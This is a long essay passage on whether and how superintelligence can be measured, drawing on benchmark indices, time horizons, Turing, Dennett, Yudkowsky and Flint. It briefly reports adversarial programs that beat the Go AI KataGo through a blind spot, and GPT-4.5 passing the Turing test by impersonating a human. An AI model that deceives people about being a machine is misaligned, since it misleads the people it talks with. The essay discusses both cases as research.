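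METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reached a different kind of ceiling. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR could add longer tasks, but someone would have to time or estimate how long people take to do them. Even then, the unit would be human working time, so a task that no human can complete would have no length on this scale. The scale therefore leaves out the most distinctive part of Bostrom's quality superintelligence, intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all.

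### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Combining many benchmarks into a single long scale is one way around saturation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this. Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks.

The method works because the benchmarks overlap. Suppose models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one. B then connects A with C, although A and C never took the same test. Ho and colleagues assume that each model m has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

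score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ (sigma) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the bracket is zero and the predicted score is 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. On a steep benchmark, as Epoch AI explains, a small gain in capability goes a long way, and the benchmark will probably saturate soon. A shallow benchmark separates models over a wider range.

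For example, Ho and colleagues estimate the capability of the original GPT-4 at 1.60 and that of GPT-5 at its high setting at 2.65. WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83 per cent for GPT-4 and 93 per cent for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 6 per cent and GPT-5 61 per cent. The same gap in capability therefore produces a difference of 10 percentage points on one test and 55 on the other.

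A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They warn that the estimated difficulties of the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models had yet done well on them. At the time, they ranked FrontierMath Tier 4 among the hardest benchmarks.

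The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so a model with twice the index value is not twice as capable. The predicted scores would stay the same if we added 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved every slope. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, and the published index rescales the results.

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that the index has no human baseline and no value that corresponds to AGI. The index can show that one model is ahead of another and how fast the best models are improving, but no score on it, however high, would show that a model is superhuman.

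People can take the tests too, but the formula makes it hard to add them. It assumes dominance, meaning that as long as the slopes are positive, whoever has the higher capability gets the higher predicted score on every benchmark. But for several years, ordinary people easily beat language models at abstract visual puzzles and lost to them on graduate-level science questions. The formula can't reproduce both results if each group has a single capability number, and which group came out ahead would depend on which of the two tests we left out. Giving each test-taker a separate number for each kind of skill would describe the situation better, but anyone who wanted a single verdict would then have to decide how much each skill counts.

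### One ability or many?

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces disagreements like this one to two conceptions of intelligence. *Realists* think that intelligence is a single, universal capacity that can be measured in any system. *Pluralists* think that there are many capacities, each tied to a context, and that no single measure covers them all. When larger models do better on many tests at once, realists can interpret this as progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists can interpret it as developers getting better at the benchmarks they chose. The paper describes a spectrum between these views. Someone could believe in a single underlying capacity and still test each domain separately, because nobody yet knows how to measure that capacity directly.

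The realists' best evidence is that scores on different tests are correlated. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called *g*. AI models show something similar. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't cleanly capture what a model can do, yet their one-number formula predicts scores fairly well, which it could not do if the abilities were unrelated. It accounts for an average of 71 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. Their capability estimates also account for 85 per cent of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks with enough data.

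But correlations can also arise when separate abilities grow together. Among people aged 2 to 20, vocabulary and running speed are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Nearly everything about AI models improved during the period that Ho and colleagues studied, as developers used more computing power and data. Comparing models of about the same overall strength is more informative, and it reveals differences that the single number doesn't capture. Claude models did better than the formula predicts on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different abilities.

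The correlations are also limited to comparisons among models. They show that a model ahead of other models on some tests is likely to be ahead of them on similar tests. A claim of superintelligence needs evidence that a model ahead of people on some tests will be ahead of them on the rest, which the correlations don't provide.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel propose dropping the sequence from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. Schwitzgebel credits Chilson with the idea in his 2023 blog post *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy*. They call an intelligence *familiar* to the degree that it resembles human intelligence, and *strange* if it combines strengths and weaknesses in a way that people don't. They argue that any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary because there is no neutral way to weight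 the many kinds of goals and environments.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank a chess program, an octopus and a lawyer on a single scale. It is less of a problem for superintelligence, because a machine with uneven abilities could still beat people at everything they care about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this unlikely. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ. A different architecture is a good reason to expect a different pattern of strengths, but it isn't clear why a machine's weakest abilities must stay below the human level.

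A further objection is that benchmark scores may not measure the model alone. Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that intelligence is a property of an agent together with its context, which can include tools, language and other agents. They compare it to a circuit with a battery, a wire and a socket, which is disposed to light a bulb although none of its parts is on its own. Likewise, an agent's performance will generally change if its context does. This fits AI testing well, since a benchmark score describes a model in a particular harness, and the human baseline describes people with particular tools and a particular amount of time.

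Barack and Jaegle also say that intelligence is incommensurable among agents, but this doesn't follow from the circuit example, since we can measure which of two complete circuits has the brighter bulb. We can also compare how much money an AI system in its harness and a canvasser with a script each raise. Their evidence for incommensurability is that agents specialise in different niches, and there they have a point. Oldenburg and colleagues give the example of desert ants, which find their way home by keeping track of distance and direction. The same method would fail badly in a forest, so it makes little sense to ask whether ants navigate better or worse than animals that use landmarks. Pluralists add that the ants and the other animals aren't solving the same problem.

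However, many of the tasks that matter for superintelligence are human tasks, such as designing bridges, whose results can be judged without regard to how they were achieved. A pluralist can deny that intelligence is one thing and still accept that a machine beats every engineer at designing bridges. The strictest pluralists reject all comparisons between different kinds of system, but Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest asking instead about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents.

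### What "virtually all domains" can mean

If there is no single underlying capacity, "superhuman in virtually all domains" has to mean that the machine beats humans in most domains on a list, and the same machine's score then depends on how someone divides up the list. Suppose a machine beats everyone at mathematics, programming and biology but loses at negotiation. It wins in three domains out of four, or 75 per cent. If we split mathematics into six branches, it wins in eight out of nine, or 89 per cent. If we leave mathematics whole and split negotiation into six kinds, it wins in three out of nine, or 33 per cent.

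Testers can reduce this problem by fixing the list before they see any results. *A Definition of AGI* takes its ten abilities from a standard psychological classification of human abilities and gives each a weight of 10 per cent. Only a score of 100 per cent counts as AGI, which requires full marks in all ten abilities, so the weights don't affect whether a system qualifies. However, they matter a great deal for scores just below 100 per cent. Because the weights are equal, a system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth would score 90 per cent, whichever ability was missing.

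It probably should matter which ability is missing. A machine that can't judge wine is weak in one domain, but one that can't tell when it is wrong is weak in medicine, law, research and almost everything else, even if that weakness is a single item on the list. Morris and colleagues recognise this when they treat learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help as key prerequisites for generality. So "virtually all" is more useful if it allows only weaknesses that leave the other domains intact. Applying that standard requires judging which tasks depend on which abilities, which can't be done just by counting wins.

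Uneven performance also occurs within a single domain. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program purely to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Yet human amateurs could easily beat this attacking program. It beat KataGo mainly by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, which worked because KataGo didn't detect the danger. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo beats strong players, the attacking program beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacking program, so these players can't be ranked from best to worst, even in one game with fixed rules.

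*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences against this weakness: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions. These experiments on Go programs are also weak evidence about today's language models. But level 5 of the grid requires a system to outperform 100 per cent of humans, and KataGo no longer met that requirement once some people knew the trick. It is still superhuman against opponents who play normally. A benchmark with a fixed set of questions resembles those opponents, because nobody chooses the next question to exploit the last mistake.

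## The argument that intelligence lies in the eye of the observer

A few amateurs could beat KataGo once they learned how it could go wrong. Learning how a machine works can also change whether people call it intelligent, even if its play stays the same. The British mathematician Alan Turing described this effect in the last section of "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, under the title "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person might consider a machine intelligent while another does not, having found out the rules of its behaviour. Ben, who saw only the printed proof, and Clara, who had the logs, are in roughly this position.

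According to Turing, we have little temptation to see intelligence in behaviour if we can explain and predict it, or if there seems to be little plan behind it. The second condition is important because people don't see intelligence in everything they can't predict, such as the balls in a lottery machine.

Turing then described an experiment, which he said he had tried in a less tidy form. A judge plays chess against an ordinary player and against a "paper machine", a person who does a computer's work by following written rules with pencil and paper. The judge may find it quite hard to tell which is which. This was the first version of the Turing test. The famous version, from 1950, replaces chess with conversation on almost any topic.

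### Turing's test as a test of the judge

Philosophers usually read the Turing test as behaviourist, meaning that a machine thinks if it behaves as a thinker would. Proudfoot (2022) argues in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* that the design of the test makes little sense on that reading. If the machine's performance were all that mattered, an examiner could give it a list of tasks. Turing instead hid the machine from an interrogator, gave it a human rival, told it to deceive, and asked how often the interrogator guessed wrong.

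Proudfoot argues that Turing took intelligence to be a *response-dependent property*, one defined by how suitable observers respond to a thing. Colour is the usual example. On some accounts, a tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in good light. She takes Turing's criterion to be that a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game.

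The criterion uses "if" rather than "if and only if" because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail. "In the actual world" excludes imaginary machines that store a reply to every possible conversation. "Average" means that the interrogator is not an expert on machines, a condition Turing set in a 1952 radio discussion.

Other scholars read Turing differently. Peter Millican thinks that Turing was warning against prejudice, and that we should try to keep emotion out of our judgments of machines. Bernardo Gonçalves objects that an "emotional" concept would be useless to someone building an intelligent machine, and would reward machines that merely deceive. Proudfoot replies that Turing used "emotional" in several ways. Turing dismissed some objections to machine intelligence as "purely emotional", but when he called the idea of intelligence itself emotional, he contrasted the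 word with "mathematical" and didn't mention bias. She also says that a test can show builders when they have succeeded without showing them how.

Her reading of the word is convincing. Whether the test rewards mere deception is partly an empirical question, and there is now some evidence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that GPT-4.5, a general-purpose language model, decisively passed the Turing test in 2025. The model's range of abilities supports Proudfoot, but it did best when the experimenters told it to play a human character.

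Shlomo Danziger holds that Turing considered a machine intelligent if society comes to see it as intelligent. This reading comes close to making intelligence a matter of popular opinion, but Turing called it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll.

### Whether a response can be objective

A response-dependent property can't be objective in the sense of being independent of any mind, but "objective" can also mean free from personal bias, and Proudfoot argues that Turing's test does well by that standard. Hiding the machine stops the interrogator from marking it down for its appearance. The human rival helps to control for people's habit of seeing minds everywhere, since an interrogator with that habit will tend to see a mind in both contestants. In early Loebner Prize contests, which were based on the test, interrogators were so afraid of being fooled that they would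 rather mistake a person for a machine than the reverse.

A tomato stays red when a colour-blind person looks at it. Similarly, under Proudfoot's criterion, average interrogators decide under the conditions of the game, so an expert's opinion doesn't count. If we gave Ben the logs, he might no longer qualify as an interrogator, but the machine's status would stay the same. Response-dependence therefore differs from the observer view, on which Ben and Clara can both be right. Once we specify the observers and the conditions, we can run the game many times and measure how the observers respond. The observer view requires the further claim that no group of observers is authoritative.

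Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing had a response-dependent account but disputes which kind. On the *transparency model*, being red is just looking red to the right people in the right light. On the *reference-fixing model*, our responses only pick out examples, and the underlying nature of those examples determines what else belongs with them. People first identified water by its look, taste and feel, but being H₂O is what makes something water. H₂O that somehow didn't seem wet would still be water, and a liquid that merely seemed like water would not be, just as fool's gold is not gold.

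Wheeler argues that Turing's account of intelligence fits the reference-fixing model, with some type of computation in the place of H₂O. Turing seems to have thought that AI experts are mistaken when they refuse to call a machine intelligent because they know how it works. On the transparency model, which Wheeler attributes to Proudfoot, they are mistaken only in that they disagree with people who know less, whereas on the reference-fixing model they can be wrong about something in the machine. Wheeler adds that the transparency model may be circular, because it explains intelligence by a judgment that requires intelligence to make.

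Wheeler's version makes better sense of how we treat evidence. If Clara's logs showed that the machine had copied the proof from a hidden file, we would want to change our verdict, however many average interrogators it had impressed. But his version requires intelligent things to share a type of computation, and nobody has identified one. "Intelligence" may turn out to cover different types of computation, just as "jade" covers two different minerals. The model is also hard to apply to superintelligence, because there is no agreed example we can use to fix the word's meaning, as people used samples of water to fix the meaning of "water".

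### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wrote in 1991 that intelligence is in the eye of the observer. He built mobile robots with no central plan and no internal map of the world. In an early robot, a simple layer of control steered away from obstacles while another, running at the same time, chose a place to head for. Someone watching would say that the robot had decided to go around a chair. Brooks held that the robot was "a collection of competing behaviors" and that only the observer attributed central control to it.

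Brooks meant something different from Turing's point about finding out the rules, although the slogan sounds similar. Brooks accepted that the robot avoided chairs but denied that it contained a central decision-maker. He had designed the control system, so he knew its rules as well as anyone could, and he still counted its behaviour as intelligent.

*Brooks and a robot having a hug* (2013), a blog post that quotes the passage, compares it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that the mind, too, has no central controller.

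### Patterns that are there to be found

Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. He once wrote that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. Wheeler is tempted to see this as a response-dependent account, since it defines having beliefs by what observers can predict when they attribute beliefs.

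In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes a "mild realism" about beliefs that falls between two extremes. Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, while Richard Rorty holds that the pattern of beliefs exists only in the eye of the beholder. Dennett explains his position with pictures made of 900 dots, each showing five black bars with varying amounts of random error.

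Sending a picture of bars dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, the sender can describe the bars and list the nine exceptions at about ten bits each, which takes far fewer bits. If each dot has an even chance of being wrong, listing the exceptions saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Giving each picture a short name would not help, because a system that can name every possible picture needs names as long as the dot-by-dot copies. Creatures with different senses might notice patterns that we miss, but those patterns would exist before anyone noticed them.

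His other example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway and played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. These rules determine everything that happens, and all of it is visible. Yet a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer, so it can play chess. By one estimate, an arrangement that contains a general-purpose computer and can also copy itself would need about ten trillion cells.

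Someone who knew only the rule could predict such a chess player perfectly, one tick at a time, but would need an enormous amount of calculation. Someone who also realised that the cells were playing chess could predict the next move by working out which move is best, often in seconds. Treating the arrangement as a chess player therefore takes more knowledge than treating it as a mass of cells. It also gives a less certain prediction. Dennett says that the intentional stance usually rules out only about 90 per cent of the legal moves, which would leave three in a position with thirty.

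The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether a being that could calculate every physical cause would still need the intentional stance. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett's answer is that some predictions can be made only from higher-level perspectives, so anyone who never adopts them misses something real.

Observers still have a role in this account. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both get rich, so both patterns are real, and there may be no answer to which is right. Ben and Clara could differ in the same way. "It finds proofs" is a good rough guide to what the machine will do next, while "it searches and filters" also predicts that it will struggle where it has no proof checker. Ben and Clara can use different descriptions even though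 the machine's abilities are the same for both.

A possible weakness is that the length of a description depends on the language, just as the Legg–Hutter score depends on the reference machine. A faint pattern in 900 dots might count as real in one language and not in another. But for a chess player made of trillions of cells, the pattern shortens the description so much that the choice between two sensible languages would hardly matter.

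### The argument step by step

Turing, Brooks and Dennett each connect intelligence with an observer, but none of them says that it is only a matter of the observer's ignorance. The argument for the observer view of superintelligence needs that stronger claim. It can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. People ascribe intelligence to something when they can't see how it reached a result.
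2. They withdraw the ascription once they learn how the mechanism works.
3. The best explanation is that the concept of intelligence tracks the observer's ignorance.
4. "Super" marks the extreme case, in which the observer can't follow at all.

So calling a machine superintelligent reports how little the speaker understands of it.

### Ascribing what we can't follow

People often see intelligence in what they can't understand. Turing wrote that playing chess against a paper machine gives a definite feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive, even though the machine only follows written rules.

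But people can see intelligence in a result even when they understand how it came about. A student who follows every line of a teacher's proof doesn't think the teacher any less intelligent. Sometimes people see the intelligence only once they understand. When a grandmaster gives up a queen to force checkmate, a beginner may see a blunder until somebody explains the move. Ignorance isn't sufficient either, as the lottery balls show. At most, the premise describes what happens when a result looks purposeful and we can't tell how it came about.

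### Withdrawing it once we know

The evidence that observers withdraw the label "intelligent" is the *AI effect*, in which people stop regarding something as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Turing noticed this in 1952, saying that as soon as we can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, we regard the process as "unimaginative donkey work". He was tempted to define thinking as the mental processes that we don't understand.

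Scientific American gives two later examples. Chess had been a proxy for thinking, but it mattered less in discussions of intelligence after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine real intelligence in this way to keep humans distinct.

Hofstadter himself remarked that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. The newspaper article Proudfoot cites for this is from February 1996, just after Kasparov had won his first match against Deep Blue, though she presents the remark as a reaction to his defeat in 1997. So Hofstadter changed his mind before any machine had beaten the world champion in a match. He decided that chess needs less thought than he had supposed, but he wasn't denying that Deep Blue played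 well.

People can stop calling a chess program intelligent and still call it superhuman. Until 2020, when its developers added a neural network, the chess program Stockfish combined a search through possible moves with a formula for judging positions, and anybody could read the code. Nobody could predict all its moves without running it, but people understood how it chose them. They called it superhuman then, and they still do.

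Endgame tables are an even clearer case. To build one, a program starts from every possible checkmate with a few pieces on the board and works backwards, recording the best move in each position. Looking up a move in the finished table requires no search. The table plays these endings perfectly, including some that take hundreds of moves and that no grandmaster could play without a mistake. Hardly anyone would say the table thinks, but everyone who knows about it agrees that it plays these endings better than people.

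Explaining an ability doesn't always stop people from calling it intelligent, either. Psychologists partly understand how chess masters play. In research by Adriaan de Groot that Dennett cites, experts could accurately recall a whole position from a real game after a glance, but they did much worse when the pieces were placed at random. Their skill therefore depends heavily on familiar patterns. People still called grandmasters intelligent after learning this.

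### What prompts a judgment and what makes it true

Someone's reason for making a judgment can differ from what makes the judgment true. You might decide that a stranger is rich because of his shoes, but he could have borrowed them, and your judgment is true only if he has a lot of money. Similarly, Ben may call the machine superintelligent because he can't see how it found its proof, but it doesn't follow that he is talking about his own inability.

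Another explanation of why people ascribe intelligence and then withdraw it is that they first infer too much. A puzzling success suggests an ability that we lack, and because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, we take it as evidence of broad ability. When we learn that Deep Blue can only play chess, we correct the inference. This explains why learning how grandmasters play doesn't make us think them less intelligent, since they can also hold a conversation and plan a holiday. It also explains why we still call Deep Blue "superhuman at chess", since that phrase never implied anything about other abilities.

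This explanation works less well for today's language models. Some people refuse to call a model intelligent because they know it produces text one word or fragment at a time, even though it can do many different things. They may want to keep humans distinct, as Hofstadter would suggest, or believe that real intelligence needs consciousness. Their concept of intelligence may also exclude anything they can explain, in which case the premise would be true of how they use the word "intelligent".

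The argument has an odd consequence if it is meant to describe everyone's concept of intelligence. If intelligence depended only on the observer's ignorance, an observer could make a computer more intelligent by being worse at arithmetic. Turing saw this in his discussion of surprise. He admitted that machines often surprised him because he had worked out what they would do in a "hurried, slipshod fashion", and he agreed that such surprise doesn't show that a machine has originated anything.

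If we solve this problem by counting only the judgments of careful observers with a certain level of knowledge, we are choosing a group to decide the matter, as Proudfoot does, and Ben and Clara can no longer both be right.

### Whether "super" is the extreme case

Puzzlement and superiority can each occur without the other, so "super" does not mark the extreme of an observer's ignorance. If it did, the most baffling performances would be the most superintelligent. A good conjuror can leave an audience with no idea how a card got into a sealed envelope, but nobody concludes that the conjuror is far cleverer than every human. The endgame table performs far above the human level, yet it baffles nobody who knows how it was built.

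They often do go together, though. People might well fail to follow the work of Bostrom's quality superintelligence, for example. That would make puzzlement a symptom of superintelligence, and an unreliable one, since a long search that nobody saw can also produce a puzzling result. (Some formal definitions use unpredictability as a criterion, but they require the system to succeed as well.)

In the Scientific American article, a friend of the writer makes this argument with dates instead of logs. He says that if people in 1995 could have tried today's AI, most would have called its intelligence humanlike, "maybe even superhuman". He is probably right about their first reaction, which is good evidence that impressions change with the times. But if people then and now used the same tasks and the same comparison group, their expectations of computers shouldn't affect the answer.

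### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in February 1996 and lost the opening game. In an essay for *Time* magazine the next month, he described how the machine had offered him a pawn, as a strong human player might have done for a better position. He wrote that he could feel, and even smell, a new kind of intelligence across the table. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to reach the point where it won the pawn back, so it had not made a real sacrifice. He asked whether a move is intelligent if the machine makes it for completely different reasons from a person's.

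In the first game of the 1997 rematch, which Kasparov won, Deep Blue made a rook move near the end that seemed to have no purpose. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Kasparov and his team concluded that the machine must have looked 20 or more moves ahead and seen that the obvious alternative would lose. But Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Silver that a bug had kept the program from choosing a move, so it had fallen back on a random one.

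Campbell was in a position to know, and the story doesn't flatter his team, but it is one participant's account, published 15 years after the match. It is good evidence about the program but much weaker evidence about Kasparov's state of mind, so it can't establish the common claim that the move unnerved him so badly that he lost the match.

If both parts of Silver's account are right, the rook move is a good example of someone seeing intelligence in what he couldn't explain. It also counts against the idea that such judgments are about the observer. Besides being puzzled by the move, Kasparov had a theory about how far the machine had looked ahead, and the theory was wrong. The observer view can say that the move was intelligent relative to what he knew, but he was trying to find out how deeply the machine could calculate, because he had to play it again the next day.

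Deep Blue won the rematch by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov's impression of the machine may have affected the result. He resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon argued he could have drawn, and he might have played on if he had trusted the machine less. But the rules of chess determined what counted as a win, so anyone who reads the record of the games will arrive at the same score, even someone who thinks Deep Blue was only a very fast calculator.

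A one-point win over six games against one opponent was weak evidence that machines had surpassed people at chess, especially if Kasparov gave away half a point. Stronger evidence came in 2006, when the world champion Vladimir Kramnik played six games against Deep Fritz, a program that ran on an ordinary personal computer, and didn't win any of them. By then there was little mystery about how such programs worked.

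## How hidden search and selection produce impressive results

A spectator at the match between Kramnik and Deep Fritz knew that the program was searching through moves during its turns. Its programmers had already done part of the work by writing the formula it used to judge positions. The work behind a modern AI system's output is spread over more stages, most of which can't be seen in the output.

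Before Clara started the job that produced the proof on Ben's printout, training had adjusted the model's internal numbers step by step until it wrote better mathematics. During the job, the model could try several approaches and drop them before committing to an answer. The 400,000 filtered attempts, the harness that recycled their fragments and the two lemmas from the 1970s also contributed. Clara's logs record the attempts but may not show the last stage, which is the choice of what to publish. If her employer ran the same kind of job on 200 other theorems and got nothing, Ben would still see the same printout.

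### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed a way to measure how much optimisation has gone into a result. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he ranks all the possible outcomes and finds the share that are at least as good as the one that occurred. Then

optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

and the answer is in bits. Each extra bit means that the target was half the size.

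Suppose a courier has 1,024 possible routes and picks the fourth shortest. Four routes, including the chosen one, are at least as good, so the share is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the optimisation power is 8 bits. If we rank the routes by scenery instead, and the chosen route is the 512th most scenic, the same choice is worth 1 bit. The result also depends on the baseline. If we rank by length again but count only the 16 routes that a sensible driver would consider, and the four shortest are among them, the share is 4/16 and the power is 2 bits.

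So someone has to supply a ranking and a baseline. Yudkowsky takes the ranking from the system's own preferences, which an outsider has to infer. The outsider could cheat by choosing preferences that fit the result, since after any 30 coin tosses we could claim that somebody wanted exactly that sequence. To prevent this, Yudkowsky requires that stating a system's preferences, and how good it is at satisfying them, shorten the description of its behavior by more than the length of the statement itself. This is close to Dennett's test for real patterns.

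An observer's perspective can enter through the baseline. Yudkowsky notes that people usually compare a solution with whatever would occur to them without effort, rather than with random noise, so they give an obvious solution little credit even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He calls this quantity "impressiveness" and treats it as separate from optimisation power and more complicated, because it depends on how humans think. Ben's amazement is a response to impressiveness. But if he and Clara agreed on a ranking and a baseline, they would calculate the same number of bits, and giving Ben the logs would not change that number.

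The formula also shows how much a filter can contribute. If a system makes N random attempts and a checker keeps the best, the result will typically be in about the top 1/N of outcomes, which is log₂ N bits. For 400,000 attempts, that is about 19 bits. That is roughly enough to produce one particular four-letter word by typing random letters, but not enough to produce an interesting proof, which would be longer.

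Reusing fragments can greatly shorten a search. There are about 140 trillion possible strings of ten letters, but with a checker that confirms each letter separately, we can find the right one in at most 260 attempts. Each fragment still has to pass the checker, though, and a useful fragment of a proof is much longer than a letter and so much harder to guess. Most of the optimisation must therefore lie in the trained model that wrote the attempts and in the human mathematics it learned from, which Clara's description of a long search with a good filter leaves out.

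The number of bits is a poor measure of intelligence by itself, as readers argued in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*. One imagined a village idiot who knows the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He could achieve things that Einstein couldn't, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Another compared printing ten million identical bits with producing a nice-sounding song of the same length. Only two strings qualify for the first task, all zeros and all ones, so it scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings would qualify as a nice song, so the song scores lower even though it is much harder to produce.

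Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we immediately see the short program that does it. He had also said in the post that intelligence is *efficient* optimisation across many domains, so a high bit count in one domain was never meant to be enough. The word "efficient" matters because the formula ignores how much searching a system does, so one that finds the answer at once gets the same number of bits as one that needs a million trials. A later commenter distinguished *power*, which outsiders can judge from results, from *effort*, which depends on how the search works. In these terms, Ben saw the power and Clara also saw the effort.

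### Convergence without an onlooker

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system by how it behaves. Such a system tends to end up in a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by making a guess and correcting it in small steps. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program carries on from the new number and arrives at the same answer. Similarly, if somebody removes a wall from a building site overnight, the crew puts it back the next day. A satellite does not return to its old orbit after a nudge, so it is not an optimising system in this sense.

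We can test whether a system recovers from disturbances, and the result doesn't depend on whether anyone is impressed. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimiser, because a fence across the slope would stop it. If we add a robot that tries to get the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the fence. Flint counts the system with the robot as the stronger optimiser because it copes with more kinds of disturbance.

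The two definitions treat luck differently. If a random typist happened to produce Ben's proof, Yudkowsky's formula would give that outcome as many bits as the machine's, but Flint's definition would exclude the typist because random typing wouldn't reliably produce the proof again.

Flint also treats the crew, the bricks and the site as one system, without first deciding which part does the optimising. This suggests that we can find out which parts of Clara's set-up matter by disturbing them. If we deleted half of the drafts in the first week, the model would probably write more and still reach a proof. If we replaced the proof checker with one that accepts everything, the job would almost certainly end with a wrong proof. The checker is therefore part of the optimising system, even though it wrote none of the mathematics. Someone still has to decide where to draw the system's boundary and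 which disturbances to try, but after that anybody can run the test.

### One success in a thousand attempts

Repeated attempts can turn a low success rate into a high one. Suppose a system solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts, its attempts are independent, and a perfect checker identifies any correct answer. The chance that 5,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7 per cent, so the system succeeds about 99.3 per cent of the time. A reader who saw only the published answers could not tell this system from one that solves the same problem 99 per cent of the time in a single attempt.

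The table below assumes that each attempt costs $1 and takes ten minutes, and that the first system stops as soon as the checker accepts an answer.

| | Up to 5,000 attempts | One attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a perfect checker | 99.3% | 99% |
| Average cost | about $993 | $1 |
| Average time, one attempt after another | about 7 days | 10 minutes |
| Success with no checker | 0.1% | 99% |
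| Accepted answers that are right, if the checker also passes 1% of wrong ones | about 9% | over 99.9% |

Spending $5,000 to run the first system on 5,000 computers would remove the difference in time, because it would finish in ten minutes. But more computers can't make up for a missing or faulty checker. In 1,000 attempts, about one answer is right, but a slightly faulty checker also accepts about ten wrong ones, so most of the accepted answers are wrong. Much of what people would want from a superintelligence, such as negotiating a treaty, has no checker that anyone could consult 5,000 times.

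The calculation also depends on the attempts being independent. A success rate of one in 1,000 could instead mean that the system always solves one problem in 1,000 and never solves the others, so more attempts wouldn't help. To find out, someone has to run the system on the same problem several times and report the failures.

### The same model in two harnesses

A harness can greatly change a score without adding any search. ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The lower score came from its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model selects. The higher score came from its Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets too long.

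| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

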